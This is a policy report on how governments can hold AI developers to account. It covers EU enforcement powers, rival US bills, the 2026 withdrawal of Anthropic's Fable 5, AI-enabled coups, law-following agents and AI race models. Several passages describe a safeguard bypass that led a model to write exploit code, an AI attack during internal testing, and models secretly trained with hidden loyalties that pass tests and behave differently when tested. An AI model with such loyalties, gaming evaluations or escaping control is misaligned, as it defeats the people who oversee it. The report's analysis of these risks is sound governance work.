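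Regulators and state attorneys general can seek fines if a law covers the conduct. Under SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation, even fifty violations would cost a large developer at most $50 million. An order to stop is the most powerful remedy and the hardest to get. An American court can issue one in a lawsuit, but no federal agency has a power designed to halt a dangerous AI model.

### The European Commission's powers

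The European Commission does have such a power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. These rules also apply to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU. The strictest rules cover models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

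The Commission can start by asking a developer for documents. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code. A warning from the Commission's scientific panel can also lead to an evaluation. If the results raise a serious concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market.

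A developer that ignores such a request, or refuses access, risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. A single body can therefore demand information, ask questions about it and impose a consequence, whereas no American body can do all three for frontier models.

The Commission could not use these powers when the Hugging Face attack happened, because they took effect three weeks later. It is also unclear how far they cover a model that a company is still testing, because much of the AI Act applies only once a developer has put its model on the market. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. EU cases against technology companies often take years, so it will probably be some time before anyone can judge the new powers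 by a completed case.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate his administration's AI strategy. The name reflects his instruction to officials to call AI "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which has 120 days to send the president recommendations. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this period began when the group adopted its charter on 15 October, which would put the deadline at 12 February 2027. Counting from 4 October would make it 1 February.

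Its leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of its vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks and similar problems. The group also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. According to a White House account that Stan cites, the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

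The Force's first case concerned Anthropic, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. MeriTalk (2026), a news site about government technology, reports that Clayton told the company to help the organisations affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. Clayton also said, "If your product does that, you are responsible," and dismissed the idea that a developer could escape blame because its system had acted autonomously.

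A company that depends on the government's goodwill may well comply with an instruction like this. But nobody has said what would happen if it refused, and a smaller company, or one on worse terms with the White House, could reasonably expect different treatment. Clayton has said the group is considering mandatory incident reporting. Until Congress acts, the Force can question and pressure developers, but only a body with its own legal powers could impose a formal penalty.

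### Five federal proposals

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. The commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the act's main provisions went from a discussion draft to a formal bill in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that this original version would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

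Trahan has since revised the bill, and several competing proposals have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two proposals from early December: the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, is narrower and deals mainly with national security. Anthropic has also given members of Congress its own draft bill, which the law firm Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

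| Proposal | Who can stop a release | On what ground | Who tests | If the government hasn't decided | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous; it must also meet federal safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Testing comes before deployment, including internal deployment | Remain |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | The model has no approval | Independent verification organisations | The model waits | Remain |
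| FRONTIER Act (revised) | New regulator in the Commerce Department | The model is dangerous; no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Release goes ahead unless the regulator blocks it | Remain |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA), under Commerce Department rules | The developer hasn't carried out the NSA's recommendations on cyber, chemical, biological or radiological threats | NSA | Release may go ahead after the review period | — |
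| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Outside evaluators registered with the department | Release goes ahead unless a judge halts it | Some overridden |

Under Anthropic's draft, the risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model could shut down the billing systems of a region's hospitals and cause $400 million in damage. No matter how likely the attack was, the Commerce Department would have no grounds to go to court unless lives were also at risk. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could block the model if she judged it too dangerous.

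Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents that leading AI companies have recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The government might still be able to use the power, because the draft's test is foreseeable risk, and a minor accident can be good evidence of a more damaging one to come. But a judge would probably be harder to convince with a forecast than with evidence of actual losses.

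Requiring a judge's approval makes the power harder to abuse, since the government must show evidence to someone outside the administration before it can act. But getting approval takes time, and the judge may have to choose between two sets of experts on a question that few people understand. The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Under the other proposals, companies could presumably still challenge a decision afterwards, as they can with most federal agencies' decisions, but the model might stay off the market in the meantime.

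The American AI Security Act gives the NSA 30 days to review a model, which can be extended by another 30. MeriTalk reports that a developer could deploy the model if the government failed to finish in time. If an agency with enough staff for two reviews at once received five models in the same month, the other three could be deployed with little or no examination, which would give developers a reason to submit their models together.

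A licensing system such as the one in the MONITOR Act reverses this. If the regulator is short of staff, companies have to wait to release their models and bear the cost of the delay. That is safer in the short run, but it would also delay harmless models that could help hospitals or defend computer networks. Congress could reduce the problem under either system by paying for enough testers.

The bills also differ over who those testers should be. Gottheimer argues that private organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Schiff, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), called for independent monitors inside AI companies, and his bill relies on outside organisations. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators would not depend on the companies' fees, but the government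 would have to compete with developers to hire them.

Supporters of a federal power to block models used to offer industry relief from state AI laws in return. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combined such a power with a clause overriding state AI laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The revised version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, so the bill may have lost its main Republican supporter by preserving the states' powers.

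### Whether governments should be able to block a release

The main argument for blocking a release is that other consequences come too late. A fine or a damages award can discourage a company from taking risks, but it can't undo the theft of a model's weights or the spread of a pathogen. It also discourages less when the possible harm is larger than the company could pay for. A developer worth $1 trillion has no more to lose from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $1 trillion one.

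Competition is another reason, because if an evaluator finds a serious problem a week before launch, managers may want to delay but fear that a rival will take their customers. A regulator that applied the same rule to both companies would remove part of that fear. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes an outline for legislation in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic backed independent testing, with government authority to block unsafe models. His support lends the proposal some credibility because his own company would be subject to that authority, but Anthropic would also benefit from rules that it could meet more easily than its competitors could.

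Opponents worry about mistakes and abuse. Officials who get blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a useful product will tend to be too cautious. A government that can block a model can also threaten to block it to win an unrelated concession, or go easier on a company whose chief executive is friendly with the president. President Trump has said that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". That seems exaggerated if an agency would block only unusually dangerous models, but it is more plausible if a licensing system delays every release by months.

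Others think blocking individual releases is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, meaning systems that match or exceed human abilities. If no test can show that such a system is safe, a regulator who approves it after testing is guessing. But a ban would require a test for which systems count as superintelligent, and developers would have a strong incentive to dispute the results.

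The Hugging Face attack raises a more practical objection. It happened during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so a government that controlled only releases would have had nothing to block. Even the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others.

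The SAFE AI Act deals with this better, because its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a stated amount of human oversight. Such rules would closely regulate a company's research, so the government would need better evidence and more skilled staff than it would to stop a single product. The case for a narrow emergency power, with a quick appeal to a judge, seems fairly strong, but whether to license every model depends much more on whether the government can do the tests competently.

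None of the bills is close to becoming law. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) suggests that some sceptical Republicans may help them. But Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber. By Lau and colleagues' seat counts, Democrats would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

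### After the ruling

Winning a case doesn't guarantee that anything will change. Pi and Lichner examined 43 disputes in which patients, workers, campaigners or regulators demanded changes from organisations that built or used AI. They drew the disputes from an incident database, earlier studies and the press, and traced how each organisation responded. The cases concern benefit systems, facial recognition, chatbots and similar technology more than frontier models escaping from tests. Because these disputes attracted public attention, they show how organisations resist but not how often.

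The longest dispute that Pi and colleagues describe in detail concerns Idaho, which used a formula to set budgets for people receiving care through Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. When recipients challenged cuts to their budgets, the state claimed that the formula was a trade secret. The recipients changed their argument, saying that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a court-mandated replacement for the formula. Pi and colleagues found that Idaho had still not fully put the replacement in place by 2026, fourteen years after the dispute began.

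Other organisations gave way gradually. In Arkansas, where an algorithm cut many people's hours of home care, the state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted a wider review. It eventually abandoned the system after lawsuits and public anger. Another organisation appealed against a fine and continued the disputed practice during the appeal. Cruise, a self-driving car company, left out of its report to Californian regulators that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Such omissions also delay the remedy, because the regulator must first find out what happened.

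Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has largely avoided paying fines from several European data protection authorities by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction. It has no base in the EU and no assets there for them to seize. The large AI developers would find this harder because they earn money from European customers they would not want to lose. A smaller developer that gives its model away online might find it easier.

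Some disputes ended within a year. In 2020 the British government dropped an algorithm that had set students' A-level grades, and Stanford University quickly stopped using one that had decided which staff should get COVID-19 vaccines first. In these cases people could see the harm at once, knew who had caused it, and could point to an alternative that was easy to adopt. Pi and colleagues found that organisations resisted much longer when the harm lay in the future and the demand threatened their main interests. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training powerful AI.

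A frontier developer ordered to withdraw its best model would have far more to lose than Stanford did. If the order depended on a forecast of harm, the company would also have stronger grounds for an appeal. If it could keep selling the model during the appeal, it would gain from every month of delay. A licensing system removes that incentive because the company can't sell the model until it has a license. Daily fines can also discourage delay when a model is already in use. The AI Kill Switch Act would fine a company up to $20 million for each day it defied an emergency order, or up to $600 million over 30 days.

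## Holding governments to account for how they control and use AI

The bills before Congress would give officials more power over AI developers, so somebody has to be able to hold those officials to account too. Governments act as *gatekeepers* when they decide or influence which models private companies release and who may use them, and as *users* when they run AI in their own work, such as assessing benefit claims or analysing intelligence. Bad gatekeeping mostly hurts a company and its customers, while government misuse of AI often harms citizens who cannot switch to another provider.

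Secrecy makes it harder to hold governments to account for both controlling and using AI. An official who blocks a model because it can break into banks has a good reason not to publish the method, and an intelligence agency won't explain how its software picks people to watch. But secrecy can also hide a mistake or a grudge. Urgency weakens accountability further, because officials act first and answer questions later, when the decision may be hard to undo.

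Governments and developers also depend on each other. In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that the US government needs the leading developers for its strategic edge and the stock market, while the developers will accept a great deal of control to stay in the race. He expects this dependence to deepen. A company waiting for officials to clear its next model has a reason to keep quiet if it sees a department misusing the last one. A department that relies on the company's model will also hesitate to punish it.

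### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI testing on 21 May but cancelled the event. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, he disliked the text and didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a version without ceremony on 2 June.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to select those partners.

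The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also creates no rights enforceable in court. That is standard wording for an executive order, but it means developers cannot sue under the order if officials treat them unfairly.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

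On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter to cut off access for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally.

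The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model before, but he considers the legal basis at least plausible.

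Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. One rule the department cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Answering questions over the internet also may not count as exporting a model, since the user never receives the model's weights. The department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could reply that access gives away the technology, because a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. But under the department's earlier guidance, potential access alone did not count as releasing a technology.

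The government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. 9to5Mac reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. These conditions seem reasonable, but Anthropic accepted them while its best products were off the market, and outsiders couldn't see what else officials had asked for.

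### The government's security case

The government had grounds for concern. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 used the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept that ability from the public. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past some of those safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

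David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. If so, officials tried a milder step first. They also had to act before they knew what the bypass made possible. If it could help an attacker shut down a hospital network, delaying a week for consultation might do much more damage than losing a week of sales. Attackers might also have learned the method from a detailed public explanation.

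Anthropic answered that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its older and smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 protected hardly anyone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so the government could repeat the test. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

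The ban was also poorly matched to the danger. An American criminal could use the bypass as easily as a foreign one, and Rozenshtein points out that the order might have kept some of Anthropic's own researchers from working on the repair. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. There may have been a good reason for this, but the Defense Department was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the restriction. Because the government didn't publish its reasons, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was acting on a security judgement or retaliating against Anthropic.

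Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee, testifying that it was based on the government's evaluation of the risk and that the law required no review by other departments. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House beforehand.

### GPT-5.6 and the claim of unpublished licensing

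OpenAI received no such order, but on 26 June it limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 companies at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the participants. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which companies were participating. The difference matters because officials could exclude a company only if they had the power to approve the list.

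CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then examined the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios on 7 July that the administration had given the "green light", and OpenAI planned a public launch for 9 July. A White House official replied in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted".

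Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, had argued otherwise on 26 June in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He claimed that the voluntary scheme was really involuntary licensing, and that even the administration did not know what a company had to do to get a licence. Ball now works at OpenAI, and officials were holding back the company's model when he wrote the essay. The essay carries a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views.

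Ball's claim is literally true of Fable 5, since the Commerce Department demanded an export licence. Whether it is true of GPT-5.6 depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, which nobody outside the talks knows. But Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. A developer that hears this weeks after the government shut down a competitor's model will probably not feel free to skip the test. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating who could use new models, which developers had previously decided (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

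Ball wrongly predicted that officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. They cleared both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 for the public within two weeks, although the government had not published a standard.

He was right about the secrecy. Officials showed the finished framework to selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model and log who uses it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered.

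Ball's employer would gain from clearer rules, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also judged the framework voluntary in name only. According to DW, OpenAI says this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Ball accepts that the government's security concerns are legitimate, but he complains that officials ignored warnings for a year and then had to improvise.

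### How to make a gatekeeper answer for its decisions

Some secrecy and speed are unavoidable in an emergency, so safeguards need to work alongside them. Six seem especially useful, and few of them existed in 2026.

| Safeguard | Order against Anthropic | Voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | No | No; the threshold is classified |
| Written reasons | No detailed reasons, according to Anthropic | The executive order does not require them |
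| Time limit | No fixed end reported; lifted after 18 days | 30 days for early government access; none for a request to stagger the release |
| Appeal to a court | Very limited | No enforceable rights under the executive order |
| Reports to the legislature | An official took questions at a budget hearing the next month | The executive order does not require them |
| Inspector with security clearance | No one with a specific duty to review the decision | No one named in the executive order |

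The government could publish its criteria for restricting a model while keeping its test questions secret. For example, it might announce that it will restrict a model if bypassing its safeguards lets an ordinary criminal do something that no model already on the market allows. Both sides would then know that the case depended on whether older models could do the same thing.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a more detailed scale for rating bypasses. They propose to score how much ability a bypass adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low for added ability and breadth. But it mostly involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, so it might score high for being easy to find. Officials could still disagree about the total,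 and they should not simply adopt a scale that the companies wrote.

A time limit would force officials to justify an emergency order while it still mattered. If such orders lapsed after 14 days unless a judge extended them, the government would have had to defend this one by 26 June. The judge could hear the secret evidence in private, as American judges already do in some intelligence cases.

Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued the government on 23 June. The 2018 export control law exempts the department's decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger mostly has to argue that officials broke the Constitution or exceeded their powers. The government also lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit began, and courts are often reluctant to rule on an order that no longer applies.

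An inspector with clearance could read what the public can't and tell Congress whether the evidence supported the decision. Federal departments already have inspectors general who could do this, but they need protection from the officials they investigate. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

The administration could adopt most of these safeguards by itself, but a later president could drop them just as easily, which is why the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for legislation. On 4 November Emil Michael, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, promised to publish within a week or two all the laws and regulations that apply to AI developers. A list of existing laws would help companies, but they still would not know where the classified threshold lies.

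### AI-enabled coups

The dangers are greater when a government uses AI to do the work of its own soldiers and officials. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building and voted the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the decree's defeat partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

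Seizing power has usually required many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, technicians to cut off broadcasters, and clerks to keep the government running. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn somebody. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this check.

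They describe three ways it could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to her, and the models could pass their tests and later run military equipment. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning, persuasion or weapons design, and use it to gain power until nobody could stop the group.

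Gatekeeping could also let a small group keep the best AI for itself, because officials who decide in secret who may use the strongest models could reserve those models for themselves. Sharing GPT-5.6 with 20 companies for two weeks was nothing like that, but outsiders who can't see the criteria or the list of users would struggle to notice if such an arrangement became something worse.

To prevent such a coup, the report recommends that developers set and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, check their models for hidden loyalties, and share the strongest systems with several parts of government. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If a country's military drones ran on models from three companies, a hidden loyalty in one company's model would not affect the drones running on the other two. Checking for hidden loyalties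 will be hard if models behave differently when they detect a test, and buying from three suppliers costs more than buying from one.

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that any of this will happen soon. Current AI systems cannot arrest a minister or hold a building, armies are slow to adopt new equipment, and other people would have AI too. A plotter would also have to trust his life to AI agents, which in 2026 repeatedly did things their developers had not intended.

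Someone plotting a coup would need AI only in the posts where a human's refusal would stop the plot, and a government might already have automated many of those posts to save money. Nobody has attempted such a coup, so any estimate of its likelihood is largely a guess. The claim that automation removes people who could refuse is much easier to defend, and that seems reason enough to decide what AI systems may do in an army or police force before deploying them.

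### AI systems built to obey the law

One proposal is to build the power to refuse into the AI itself. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argue that AI agents should refuse to break the law for the people they work for. If an official told such an agent to destroy records that a court had ordered him to keep, it would refuse, as a conscientious clerk might. Without this safeguard, the agent could help him commit whatever crime he chose.

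The law places duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so at present an agent has no law to obey or break. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the law-grounding problem. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest that legislators could give AI agents legal duties without giving them the rights of a person.

A harder question is who decides what the law means. Suppose the Commerce Department had told an AI agent to draft and send the letter to Anthropic. The department presumably considered the letter lawful, but some outside lawyers doubted it. If the agent accepted the department's view, it would be no check on the department. If it relied on its own reading, a machine trained by a private company could overrule an elected government. The agent could wait for a court to rule, but that might take months.

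A workable compromise might be for the agent to refuse only clear violations, such as defying a court order, and to carry out disputed instructions while keeping a record that an inspector can read. Under that rule it would have sent the June letter. The rule would stop a plotter who gave clearly illegal orders, but it might not stop a patient one who gave only orders of disputed legality or got the law changed first. It would also depend on the honesty of whoever trained the agent, because a hidden loyalty instilled in training could override it.

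### Whether state or private control is the greater danger

Some critics think the state is the main danger. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government might at first demand safety measures in return for clearing a model, and later demand concessions on what the model tells people about politics. Ball worries that if only a few organisations can use the best AI, most will be ones that are already powerful, including the federal government.

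Others are more afraid of leaving such power with companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the head of a private company should not command superintelligent AI. He preferred a government project because American checks and balances have lasted for over 200 years. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, those checks have depended partly on officials and soldiers who could refuse unlawful orders, so the long record is less reassuring if AI takes over their jobs.

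Leicht expects governments to take control of advanced AI whatever anyone prefers, because it needs chips and data centres that a state can easily reach. He would therefore divide that control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside bodies. The voluntary framework spreads its reviews across several officials, but they all work for the president, so it does little to limit his power.

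For now, an abusive government looks like the greater danger, since only the state has police and prisons, and the June episode showed how quickly it could make a leading developer withdraw its best models. That would be harder to defend if the police and the army depended on one company's AI and nobody outside the company could check whose instructions it followed.

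## Why refusing is costly for a developer, and what happened when developers refused

A frontier developer has most of what it needs to refuse. Its managers can stop a training run or hold back a model, they see the test results before anyone else, and they can go on selling the model they already have. But they may be unable to accept a delay, because a rival could use it to overtake them. How much this risk matters should depend on how close the rival is and how much the developer minds losing.

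### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a small mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

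A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the team behind can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − d. Its expected payoff from winning this way is almost exactly s − d. If it stays behind, the leader wins, and the expected payoff of the team behind is (1 − e) × s. It gains by cutting corners whenever

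s − d > (1 − e) × s,

which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader can't go above d/e without being overtaken. It has no reason to go lower, since it is already winning and would only make its own victory more dangerous. Its safety therefore settles at d/e, or at 1 if d/e is larger than 1, which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the race ends in disaster four times out of five, even though both teams want to avoid one. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the team behind could win with a safety level of about 0.5, which is worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get by losing. It stops gaining from undercutting the leader only when the leader's safety is down to 0.2, where winning and losing are both worth 0.1 to it. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.1, and if the lead then grows to 0.5, safety rises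 to 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra information usually makes the race more dangerous. In one case, two teams have maximum enmity and capabilities that vary as widely as safety does. By their formulas, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows either team's capability, and 67 percent if both teams know both. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 percent. A team that doesn't know its position has less reason to cut corners, because it may already be ahead and would gain nothing by doing so.

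More teams increase the danger in both of those cases. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than skimping on safety. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

The result on information gives little reason to oppose the disclosure laws in California and elsewhere, because it concerns what teams know about each other's capabilities. A rival can learn little from an incident report about how soon a company will finish its next AI model. The theoretical model behind the result also omits a drawback of secrecy, which is that companies can't easily agree to slow down if they can't see what the others are doing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

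### What the model leaves out

The model has a single winner, but in reality several developers earn money at once and the lead changes often. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the winner uncertain and lets the size of the winner's advantage vary. If coming second is nearly as good as coming first, nobody has much reason to take risks, and countries may even prefer a moratorium out of self-interest.

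Precautions also don't always slow a developer down. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, one reader pointed out that teams have to take some precautions for their systems to be useful. Customers don't want an agent that breaks into other companies' servers, for example. But most customers wouldn't notice any benefit from some other precautions, such as waiting three months for outside biologists to finish their tests.

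*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another simplification, the assumption that a disaster harms every team equally. That may be right for a global catastrophe, but smaller accidents mainly hurt the victims and the company responsible, which gives a developer a selfish reason for caution even if its rivals have none.

The model's most important omission may be time, because its teams choose once and can't respond to each other later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose a speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. The danger grows as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is low enough, both firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both stable. Faster safety research favours pacing, but the firms may still race even if safety research advances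 almost as fast as AI can.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a simpler game, where each player is either always safe or always unsafe. The only stable outcome is for both players to be unsafe when the maximum risk from unsafe development is below 51.5 percent, and for both to be safe when it is above 92.1 percent. Between those thresholds, either outcome can be stable, depending on what each player expects the other to do.

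In the original model, a leader that promises to be safer than d/e gets overtaken. When both outcomes are stable, however, a company could move itself and its rival to the safer one by making a promise the rival believes, and breaking that promise could move them back.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that was supposed to hold whatever its rivals did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes it as a binary trigger that required Anthropic to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

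According to press reports, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the race model predicts, since a developer with a small lead can't put much effort into safety without falling behind.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. But some former commitments became recommendations for the whole industry, including a demanding standard for protecting models from theft. The company added regular risk reports and a list of non-binding safety goals. It also promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the newest version found, took effect on 8 July and still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

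Anthropic isn't known to have paused under the old pledge, so nobody knows how much keeping it would have hurt the company. Dropping it lost the company some trust. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider all such commitments worthless. That may be too harsh, because a promise that a company would break under pressure can mislead a regulator more than an honest statement of the conditions under which it would pause. But other developers now have less reason to believe the next promise, and the repeated games suggest that this belief matters.

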